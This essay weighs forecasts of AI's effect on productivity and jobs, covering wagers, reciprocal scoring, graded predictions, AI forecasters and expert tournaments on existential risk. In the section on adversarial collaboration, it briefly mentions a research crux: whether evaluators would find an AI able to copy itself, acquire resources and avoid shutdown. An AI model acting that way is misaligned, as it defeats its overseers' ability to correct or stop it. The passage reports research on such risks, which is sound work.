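*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a post by a colleague of Brynjolfsson's, recounts Gordon's point that productivity growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s. Gordon told Marketplace that smartphones and apps were minor compared with trucks replacing horses, and he doubted that AI could automate enough tasks to have much effect on the whole economy.

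Brynjolfsson is well ahead. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, productivity grew 2.3% a year from the last quarter of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. The wager starts one quarter later, after a dip in productivity, so its average is probably slightly higher.

The wager covers 9.75 years of growth, of which 6.5 have passed. If growth has averaged $g$ so far, the rate needed over the remaining 3.25 years is

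$$g_{\text{needed}} = \left(\frac{1.018^{\,9.75}}{(1+g)^{6.5}}\right)^{1/3.25} - 1 \;\approx\; 3 \times 1.8\% - 2g.$$

The approximation works because two thirds of the time has passed. If growth had averaged 2.1% so far, Brynjolfsson would need a further 1.2% a year to win. If it had averaged 2.3%, he would need only 0.8%. In that case, he could still win after another year like 2022, when productivity fell 1.5% according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, if growth averaged about 1.8% over the rest of the remaining time.

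Revisions could still narrow Brynjolfsson's lead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.6%, then raised its estimate to 4.9% a month later. In March 2026 it lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which, together with a good fourth quarter, raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. A revision that lowered the average by 0.2 percentage points would raise the growth Brynjolfsson needs from 0.8% to 1.2%.

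Forecasters on a public Metaculus question about the wager (*Long Bets series*, 2023) gave Brynjolfsson a 48% chance of winning in October 2025 and 66% by August 2026. The later figure, based on only 14 forecasters, now looks low. Productivity growth stayed below 1% for several years in the early 2010s, so Gordon could still win, but he needs a similar slump to begin soon and last until the end of 2029.

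### What the wager can show about AI

Gordon and Brynjolfsson made their bet before ChatGPT existed, and much of the growth since may have had other causes. The economist Daniel Rock, who also expects Brynjolfsson to win, thinks any effect of AI now visible in the statistics comes from the machine learning of the 2010s, because generative AI is still too new to show up.

A win for Brynjolfsson would now be weak evidence even about generative AI. If productivity growth returned tomorrow to its 2007–2019 rate of 1.5% a year, the average for the decade would still be about 2.0%, above the bet's 1.8% threshold. So even someone who accepts Acemoglu's estimate that AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year should bet on Brynjolfsson. The threshold is also below the 2.2% average since 1947, so productivity growth could beat it by returning to normal after a weak decade, without a technological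 revolution.

A win for Gordon would be more informative, because hardly anyone who expects rapid AI adoption also expects growth below 0.8%. Even so, growth could be that low because of a deep recession, or because firms were still paying for reorganisation in 2029.

The bet also doesn't measure how workers fare. In the third quarter of 2026, workers received 52.7% of output as pay, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, while productivity grew quickly. The excited and alarmed camps both expect fast productivity growth, so the bet's result can't show which camp is right.

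A new bet on whether productivity growth will average over 3% from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2029 could be more useful. It would divide people who expect large effects from AI from people who expect small ones. A second bet, on the employment rate, would show whether workers had kept their jobs.

### Simon, Ehrlich and the choice of decade

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon made a bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who thought population growth would make natural resources scarce. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and took a notional $200 worth of each. If the metals cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would. *Luck or insight* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) reports that the real price of the basket fell 36%. Ehrlich's side paid $576.07, according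 to HumanProgress, or about 36% of the original $1,000 adjusted for inflation.

Many people took the result as proof that resources were not running out. *Luck or Skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 bets. The decade he and Simon happened to choose was among the 15 worst for him. With 25-year periods, he would have won 59%.

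Those percentages don't prove Ehrlich right either. The 98 bets overlap (1950–60 and 1951–61 share nine years), so they contain only about ten separate decades of evidence. Others have found that Simon would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large margins, as well as a single bet on the whole century. Hannah Ritchie found, in a recalculation that Econlib describes, that prices swing so much that the winner changes from decade to decade. The starting year can change the result. In *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, copper's real price in 2024 is higher than in 1980 but lower than in 1900.

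The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of decade. Ehrlich and Simon wanted to bet on different indicators in a rematch, and they never agreed on terms. According to a recalculation quoted in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, Simon would have won after 1994 on nearly all the indicators he proposed, such as life expectancy, and lost only on skin cancer.

The result of Brynjolfsson and Gordon's bet also depends on the decade they chose. With the same 1.8% threshold, Gordon would have won a bet on 2007–2019. The running employment question depends even more on its date, because it covers a single year. If AI displaces most office workers in 2032, Felix wins on the 2030 question even though Emma was right about nearly everything except the date. Asking the same question for 2028, 2030, 2032 and 2035 would take little extra work and would show whether a forecaster was wrong about the outcome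 or only about its timing.

### Bets on drastic change

A bet on an economy unlike today's needs careful wording, as the growth bet between MacAskill's and Moll's sides shows. The two sides measure growth against the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. They divide output by the number of humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population. They adjust the stakes for inflation. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, they wait for the third official estimate.

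That last clause could matter even if growth reaches a rate that most economists would call an explosion. In the extreme scenario of the Anthropic Institute's model, the economy grows 15.4% a year by 2030, or 14.8% per person with population growth of 0.5%. The bettors would still have to use the rule for close calls, and Moll's side would probably win.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep exploding, but consider economic growth of 4–5% over the next 10 to 15 years a more reasonable baseline than 10% or more. That would still be around twice the usual rate and could come with serious job losses, so if Moll wins the bet, people who expect AI to displace many workers will have little reason to change their minds.

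Money may also be worth less to the winner of such a bet. If growth explodes, MacAskill's side will be paid in a world where most people are richer. Let $v$ be the value of a dollar in that world compared with a dollar otherwise. At 4-to-1 odds, betting on explosive growth is worthwhile only if its probability exceeds

$$p = \frac{1}{1+4v}.$$

When $v$ is 1, this gives the usual 20%. When $v$ is one third, it gives 43%, so a person who thinks explosive growth is 40% likely should turn the bet down. The effect is reversed for Moll's side, who would lose money just when they needed it least. The 20% may therefore understate how likely people willing to take either side think explosive growth is. For someone who has lost a career to AI, $v$ could well be above 1. MacAskill has arranged for any winnings to go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, but by then the money may come too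 late to do much good.

Long waits cause more trouble. MacAskill and Moll may have to wait more than seven years, and since nobody has put money aside, payment depends on the loser still being willing and able to pay. The economist Bryan Caplan's bet against explosive world growth runs until 2043. In *prediction markets*, where people trade contracts like Emma's and the price serves as a probability, waiting also distorts the price. Say an event in four years is 99% certain. If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a contract that pays $1 is worth only 81 cents to them today. Unless the market pays interest on traders' money, someone who reads the price as a probability will think the event much less likely than traders do.

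Disputes over wording are common even when professionals write the questions, and organisers cancel some questions as a result. MacAskill and Moll have left unclear cases to a neutral arbiter they have not yet chosen. Choosing one now would be safer, because neither side yet knows which ruling would help it.

Very wide limits avoid most disputes but can make a bet uninformative. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer proposed to bet that the US economy would still be normal three years later. Under the terms listed by Mantic, a forecasting site, "normal" includes unemployment of up to 18% and labour force participation at ages 25–54 as low as 68%. At both limits, only about 56% of that age group would have a job, compared with 80% today, yet both conditions would still be met. Further terms quoted by zeshen allow employment in professional and business services to fall by 35%. Limits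 this wide keep an ordinary recession from deciding the bet, but Amodei's warning of 10–20% unemployment could largely come true without deBoer losing on the unemployment condition.

### When the truth comes too late

*Reciprocal scoring* gets around the wait by paying forecasters to predict one another. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the method.

1. Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate.
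2. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group.
3. The closer the prediction is to that median, the larger the prize.

Forecasts can be scored before 2030. If Emma expects the other group to work hard and aim for the truth, her best guess about their median is the same as her best guess about the truth.

The argument depends on that expectation. If everyone expected the others to lazily write 50%, writing 50% would win the prize and nobody would have a reason to do research. The paper shows that this can't last under four conditions: the prize is large enough, at least one person always does the work, the others know it, and all of them expect careful research to lead to the same answer. The last condition is doubtful for AI, because careful people have studied the same evidence and reached very different conclusions.

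In a test on questions with known answers, people randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people graded with a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a third group that had no incentive to be accurate. In a second study, superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to rank 13 US government policies by how many COVID-19 deaths each would prevent.

That second use could help with human adaptation, because it avoids a problem with conditional forecasts. Congress is more likely to fund a mass retraining programme if unemployment is already high, so a forecaster might expect *lower* employment in 2030 if the programme exists, even while believing that it helps. Reciprocal scoring lets organisers ask what would happen if the programme began today with everything else unchanged. No data will ever answer that question directly, but organisers can score the forecasts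 against a second panel's forecast.

Private information is a serious problem for this method. An engineer who has seen an unreleased AI system that the other group doesn't know about has to ignore it to win the prize. The paper suggests using large groups as a remedy. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But large groups help only with facts that outsiders can find, and AI companies keep many of theirs secret.

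The method also discourages minority views. If Emma believes 70% but expects the other group's median to be 25%, she scores best by writing 25%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that groups can agree because they share a misconception. For each long-run question, they recommend asking forecasters both how likely the event is and what the other group will forecast. Forecasters get feedback on the second answer within days, while Emma's 70% stays on record as her first answer until the employment figures arrive.

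## What past forecasts show

Nobody can check Emma's 70% forecast before 2031, but many older forecasts about AI can already be checked. Some were about what AI would be able to do, and most forecasters underestimated it. Others were about how AI would affect jobs and output. Few of those gave a date, and the best-known ones predicted upheaval that did not happen when expected.

### Forecasts of what AI can do

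In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compares 18 months of forecasts, his own and those of other groups, with what happened. His own came from a March 2025 article, which argued that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and from answers he gave to an expert panel that August. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took between six and eighteen.

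| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
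| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue of all leading AI developers, end of 2026 | $225 billion (Todd) | Not yet due, probably lower |

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel did on both benchmarks in the table, so the typical forecaster missed by more than he did.

Grading forecasts before they are due exaggerates the pattern. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of 2026 could already be shown to be too low if AI had passed the predicted score, but it could hardly ever be shown to be too high, because AI still had time to reach it. The misses are also related, since an advance in reasoning can raise scores in both mathematics and programming. Still, neither problem can account for a gap as large as the one between 32% and 94%.

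A survey about the end of 2025 avoids the first problem, because its organisers graded it after that date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was close on FrontierMath and about 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks AI to fix real software bugs, respondents expected 88% and the best model reached 81%. Their forecast of AI companies' revenue was only about half the actual figure. So people who followed AI closely erred in both directions on benchmarks in 2025, and the large underestimates came mostly in 2026.

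Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just doubled a tiny score may be closer to a good score than it looks.

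AI seems to have advanced faster in mathematics than most forecasters expected. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If the solution holds, his forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

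### The forecast that AI would speed up AI research

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most scenarios because it makes many numerical predictions. For each one, the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, calculates how fast the world has moved compared with the prediction. For example, the scenario has leading AI companies worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI took six months to reach that value, in October, so by the simplest calculation it moved at a third of the predicted pace.

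AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress by the end of 2025 was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion a year compared with the predicted $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was far behind. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The overall figure depends on how the results are combined. The graders averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, but a plain average of all 15 gives 75%.

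In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90% of the story's pace, which means the world had covered roughly 11 to 14 months of the story in 16 months. The written predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. For example, China merges its AI projects into one national effort in the story, but it had not done so. The biggest error was about public attention to AI, which had not increased in the survey the graders chose to track it.

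Progress was also well behind the forecast that matters most to the scenario, that AI would speed up AI research. After publishing the story, the graders lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers at the time of publication. As a result, their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the story's beginning.

Three months after the August grading, this result reversed. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This figure covers AI progress as a whole, so it can't be compared with the larger speed-ups in *AI 2027* for algorithms alone. In August, Lifland, Halstead and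 colleagues had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, even in their boldest forecast.

The model was badly wrong about the quantity it was built to predict, although the new evidence is also an estimate. METR would not be surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3-fold and threefold. At the low end, AI would contribute only about a 1.2-fold acceleration.

The forecasters have revised their dates in response to evidence, moving them later during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, all the forecasters expected that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Revisions this large suggest that anyone relying on the latest date should expect it to change again.

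### A panel that answers repeatedly

Most surveys of experts ask different people each time, so a change in the average may only mean that different people replied. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, surveys the same people repeatedly over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results. The members include computer scientists, people from AI companies, policy researchers and economists, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contribute about equally to the spread of their forecasts. The vast majority of forecasts are for far less progress than AI company leaders expect when they warn that superintelligence is near.

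Few of the panel's questions have reached their deadlines, but AI has already surpassed several forecasts. Todd's FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro answers come from this panel. The LiveCodeBench Pro question was part of a round on whether AI would accelerate its own development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes that round.

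In a survey in April and May 2026, experts and members of the public forecast how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among the public. Three days before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

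The median expert in the same survey expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at that reliability in 2030. When the survey opened, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. If the horizon had kept doubling every 196 days, METR's average since 2019, it would have reached eight hours by August 2027. The median expert was therefore forecasting a marked slowdown, at a time when progress was faster than that average.

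Superforecasters and experts have both slightly raised their expectations for AI in 2040. On a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

In February 2026, panel members considered rapid AI progress more likely than they had before, but their economic forecasts barely changed. These views can be consistent. Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected rapid AI progress to add only about 0.9 percentage points to yearly growth before 2030. Someone who shares that view and raises their probability of rapid progress by ten percentage points should raise their growth forecast by less than 0.1 percentage points. Such forecasts would change noticeably only if people revised their beliefs about how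 rapid AI progress affects the economy, and higher benchmark scores give them little reason to do that.

### Predictions of job losses

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) estimated that 47% of US workers were in occupations with more than a 70% probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne first judged, with the help of machine-learning researchers, whether computers could do the work of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702. The paper suggests that computers could take over the jobs in this group "perhaps over the next decade or two", but doesn't estimate how many they would take over. Many people nonetheless took 47% as the share of American jobs that computers would eliminate, and it became the most quoted prediction of job losses.

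About 80% of Americans aged 25 to 54 have a job today, compared with about 76% in 2013. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because in 2013 the job market was still recovering from the financial crisis. These figures refute the popular version of the claim but not Frey and Osborne's paper. A fairer test is whether they picked the right occupations. They gave developers of application software a 4% chance of being automatable and fashion models 98%. Programming has since become one of the things AI does best, so in this case they underestimated the technology.

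In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten, and advised against training more radiologists. The advice implied that radiologists would lose their jobs, but he gave no date for that. A doctor who ignored him and began the five-year American residency that year qualified in 2021, when the profession was still hiring. The ten years have now passed too. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has conceded he was wrong about jobs.

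The deadlines for several warnings from 2025 have not passed. Dario Amodei's warning about unemployment gave a range of one to five years, which ends in May 2030. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 and would have to rise by about 1.7 percentage points a year to reach 10% in time. That would be fast, but unemployment rose faster after December 2007, going from 5% to 10% in less than two years. Today's low rate is evidence against an early wave of layoffs, but it gives little indication of whether one will come later.

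### Whether forecasters expect AI to spread too fast

One forecasting tournament offers a rough test of whether people underestimate how fast AI improves and overestimate how fast it spreads. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, and by June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) finds that forecasts were too low for benchmarks and slightly too high for economic indicators, though the error for economic indicators was small enough to be chance.

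More recent forecasts of AI's spread were too low. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of their work by the end of 2025, but people used it for 5.7%. Forecasters also underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. Even *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress than almost anyone else did, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

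The predictions that proved too high were about employers doing without people, and they mostly came from different forecasters than the predictions that proved too low. Hinton expected radiologists to become unnecessary, but the superforecasters who underestimated AI's progress on FrontierMath did not. Few people have both underestimated the technology and overestimated its effects. Todd came closest, with benchmark forecasts that were too low and a revenue forecast that was probably too high, but he correctly expected most of the economy to carry on much as normal.

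Forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve and how readily people would use and buy it, while those who predicted that employers would soon need far fewer workers have been wrong or too early. The patient camp would expect this if firms take much longer to reorganise than to buy a subscription. However, only a few job-loss predictions had clear dates, and most of those were about AI far weaker than today's.

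### Which predictions people remember

How accurate forecasters look can depend on who collects their forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records the "loudest" public predictions about AI. Only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 came true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By contrast, the State of AI Report, an annual review, grades all 69 predictions it has published since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

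The first record looks much worse, but five predictions are too few to be sure. A forecaster who is right 48% of the time, as the annual review was, would get at most one of five right about a fifth of the time. Widely repeated predictions also tend to be extreme, because people rarely repeat a forecast that a field such as radiology will change gradually. Neither hit rate measures skill, because a forecaster can raise it by choosing safer predictions.

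The ledger alone would lead a reader to expect AI to disappoint, but selection can also bias readers the other way. Ege Erdil's list of failed extrapolations consists of predictions that AI would struggle with tasks it soon learned, so a reader who knows only that list will expect AI to beat every forecast. A fair sample has to include forecasts that people wrote down before anyone knew which would be memorable.

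Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to grade. Karger and colleagues quote OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, predicting that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear, and JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, saying that AI "will eliminate jobs". Without a number or a date, these statements can't turn out false. Sometimes two graders disagree about nearly the same claim. The ledger marks Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. The AI Futures Project judged its own statement that AIs would function "more like employees" that year to be fairly accurate, citing the success of coding agents. Both verdicts are defensible because neither prediction specified how many agents would be enough or what work they would have to do.

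Even careful organisers can misdescribe a forecast. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would eventually say that AI progress by 2030 had matched a rapid scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The organisers first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after a critic objected, as the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show. The expected share of the panel can differ a lot from the probability of rapid progress. Suppose a forecaster is certain that progress will be fairly fast and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. The forecaster should then answer 23%, despite seeing no chance that most of the panel will call it rapid.

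### Whether accuracy about AI carries over to jobs

AI company leaders have been more accurate about AI than superforecasters, but some of their advantage probably comes from seeing models before anyone else does. Developers can learn a good deal about next year's benchmark scores from an unreleased model, but much less about whether an insurer will reorganise its claims department. The leaders' record is therefore a weaker reason to trust Amodei's forecast about unemployment. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise in six months can take up to three times as long. Applied to Amodei's one to five years, the rule would extend the period to 2040, so it gives little help here.

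Superforecasters and economists have the opposite record. They underestimated AI but correctly expected it to have little effect on employment by 2026. They deserve only modest credit for that, because nearly everybody expected the same. Todd did, and *AI 2027* forecast little effect until late 2026.

The two results are more informative together than separately. Someone who had learned in early 2025 that AI would score 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026 might well have expected more disruption to employment than has occurred. Progress in AI was a surprise but employment was not, which slightly favours the fast-adjustment view. The evidence is weak because employment would look the same if large job losses were on the way but AI took a few years to spread through the economy. It also can't show whether workers displaced by AI would find new jobs, since few have been displaced so far.

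A better test would compare forecasters' conditional predictions with events. If 2030 matches the rapid scenario in Karger and colleagues' survey, the organisers can grade the economists' forecasts for that scenario without penalising anyone for having thought it unlikely. Until then, nobody has a track record on the question that divides the two sides. Accuracy about AI progress has been a poor substitute for one at least once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a 2022 tournament on existential risks underestimated AI progress, whatever their views about its consequences.

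### AI systems as forecasters

AI can now make its own forecasts. Metaculus regularly pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems on questions that resolve within months. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Period | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
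| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) finds in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. The top four individuals were still human professionals. Anyone extrapolating from the first four rows would have expected AI to fall further behind.

Other evidence of parity has weaknesses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* relies on a benchmark whose human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed set of human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. It does not apply to the Metaculus contest, where both teams answer the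 same questions in the same season.

Some AI systems may also rely on human judgement more than is apparent from their scores. ForecastBench includes questions from prediction markets and shows the AI the current price. *The copier line* examines 423,396 such forecasts from 527 entries. After correcting for the number of comparisons, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the price they were shown, and none was significantly more accurate. Copying a good price is sensible, but it would not help much in forecasting US employment in 2030, because there is no active market on that question.

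AI forecasts could still be useful for the dispute over jobs. Experts tire after a few dozen questions, but an AI system can estimate the employment rate under hundreds of combinations of assumptions about AI progress, adoption and job finding. People can then check whether the answers contradict one another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges, because AI's success on ordinary questions may not extend to them. They are also hard to grade, since only one of the imagined futures can happen. And no forecaster, including an AI with an excellent record on questions about next month, has a record yet of predicting what happens to office workers when AI can do most of their work.

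## Why debate and early evidence have not produced agreement

People who disagree about AI have been arguing for years, sometimes for prize money. Two experiments by the Forecasting Research Institute tracked their forecasts. Both were mainly about threats to humanity's survival, so they offer only indirect evidence about jobs, but few other studies have tested whether long, well-organised debate brings forecasts about AI closer together.

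### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar threats. They worked in teams and could win prizes for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions about the distant future, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts.

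One tournament question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2100. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the gap between the groups widened over months of argument, as the superforecasters' median probability fell from 5% to 2.5% and the AI experts' stayed at 25%.

The 25% forecast is less reliable than it looks. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) shows that it is the median of just five AI experts. In a survey soon after the tournament, 23 AI experts gave a median of 5% for 15% growth by 2100, and 78 superforecasters gave 3%. The survey also asked about "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as the same 15% growth, and the AI experts gave a median of 15%. Their two medians are inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The survey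 offered no reward for accuracy, so people may have answered carelessly. Still, if a different label can triple a forecast, it is hard to tell whether an opponent's argument has changed it.

On other questions, the disagreement looks more substantial. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Debate brought the superforecasters closer to one another on when an advanced AI system would arrive. The spread of their estimates fell by 38%, while the spread among the nine AI experts who answered rose by 35%.

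By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute graded the forecasts on them. On four AI questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts had given 24.6%. One of these results was an AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. But the experts were further off than the superforecasters on some climate technologies, such as the price of green hydrogen, and overall the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical member of either group did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

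Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-run risks. If the best forecasters had mostly shared one view of the long run, the others would have had a reason to adopt it. But few of the 38 questions were about AI, so the scores mostly measured skill at forecasting other subjects. One of the questions that resolve in 2030 is about labour force participation in OECD countries, which will be a more relevant test for the dispute over jobs.

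### Two months of organised disagreement

Some readers of the tournament results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for worrying about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) tested this in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

1. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The two groups disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse) by 2100.
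2. Participants read background material and argued on a private forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.
3. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with somebody from the other group. Each summarised the other's view, and together they looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds.
4. The organisers collected about 250 ideas and turned 33 of them into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these and about an hour on each of the four most promising.

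The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Questions about AI's near-term effects on the economy were not strong cruxes. Most of the questions that mattered to one group mattered much less to the other.

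Misunderstanding was probably not the main problem, since by the end each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did. Like the economists, the two groups agreed about what AI would be able to do but disagreed hugely about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

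Each group also treated its own expected outcome as the default. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned group replied that many things would have to go right for it to survive. People can argue about jobs in the same way. An economist can point out that mass unemployment requires AI to keep improving, firms to adopt it quickly, few new jobs to appear and workers to be unable to move. An engineer can point out that a displaced accountant needs a new occupation, an employer willing to hire a beginner, decent pay, and work that AI won't take over next. If each condition on a list independently has an 80% chance of being met, all four are met only 41% of the time. Each person can therefore multiply the chances on their own list and conclude that the outcome the other expects is unlikely.

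The results give too gloomy a picture of what early evidence could do in the dispute about jobs. Anyone who reasons consistently must hold a probability today that equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. This limits how often they can expect a large change of mind. If $p$ is today's probability of an event and $b$ is a higher one, then

$$P(\text{later probability is at least } b) \le \frac{p}{b}.$$

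A sceptic who gives an AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, however good the evidence. But someone who gives the fast-AI view a 20% chance of being right could have up to a 25% chance of ending at 80%. The economic question can also be settled sooner, because employment data for 2030 will be direct evidence about 2030 but only indirect evidence about what will happen by 2100.

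### Weak arguments and strong starting beliefs

Asterisk's August 2026 essay offers an explanation for the lack of agreement. Its author is almost certainly the economist Matt Clancy. The author claims to be a sceptic and to have taken part in the magazine's 2023 debate about explosive growth. That debate, *The Great Inflection?*, was between Clancy and Besiroglu, and Clancy's *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* identifies him as the sceptic.

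The essay claims that people hold strong starting beliefs and that both sides' arguments are weak. Those beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence, "almost none of which is directly related to AI". For instance, an economist may have spent decades studying labour markets that recovered from each wave of automation, and an engineer may have watched AI beat one forecast after another, but neither has seen what happens when AI can do most office work.

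The essay acknowledges that it would be circular to call an argument weak because it fails to persuade people, so it examines the arguments themselves. In Jones and Tonetti's bottleneck model, growth passes 20% and keeps accelerating under some assumptions, but continues as usual under others. People will favor the assumptions that fit what they already expect, so the model gives them little reason to change their minds.

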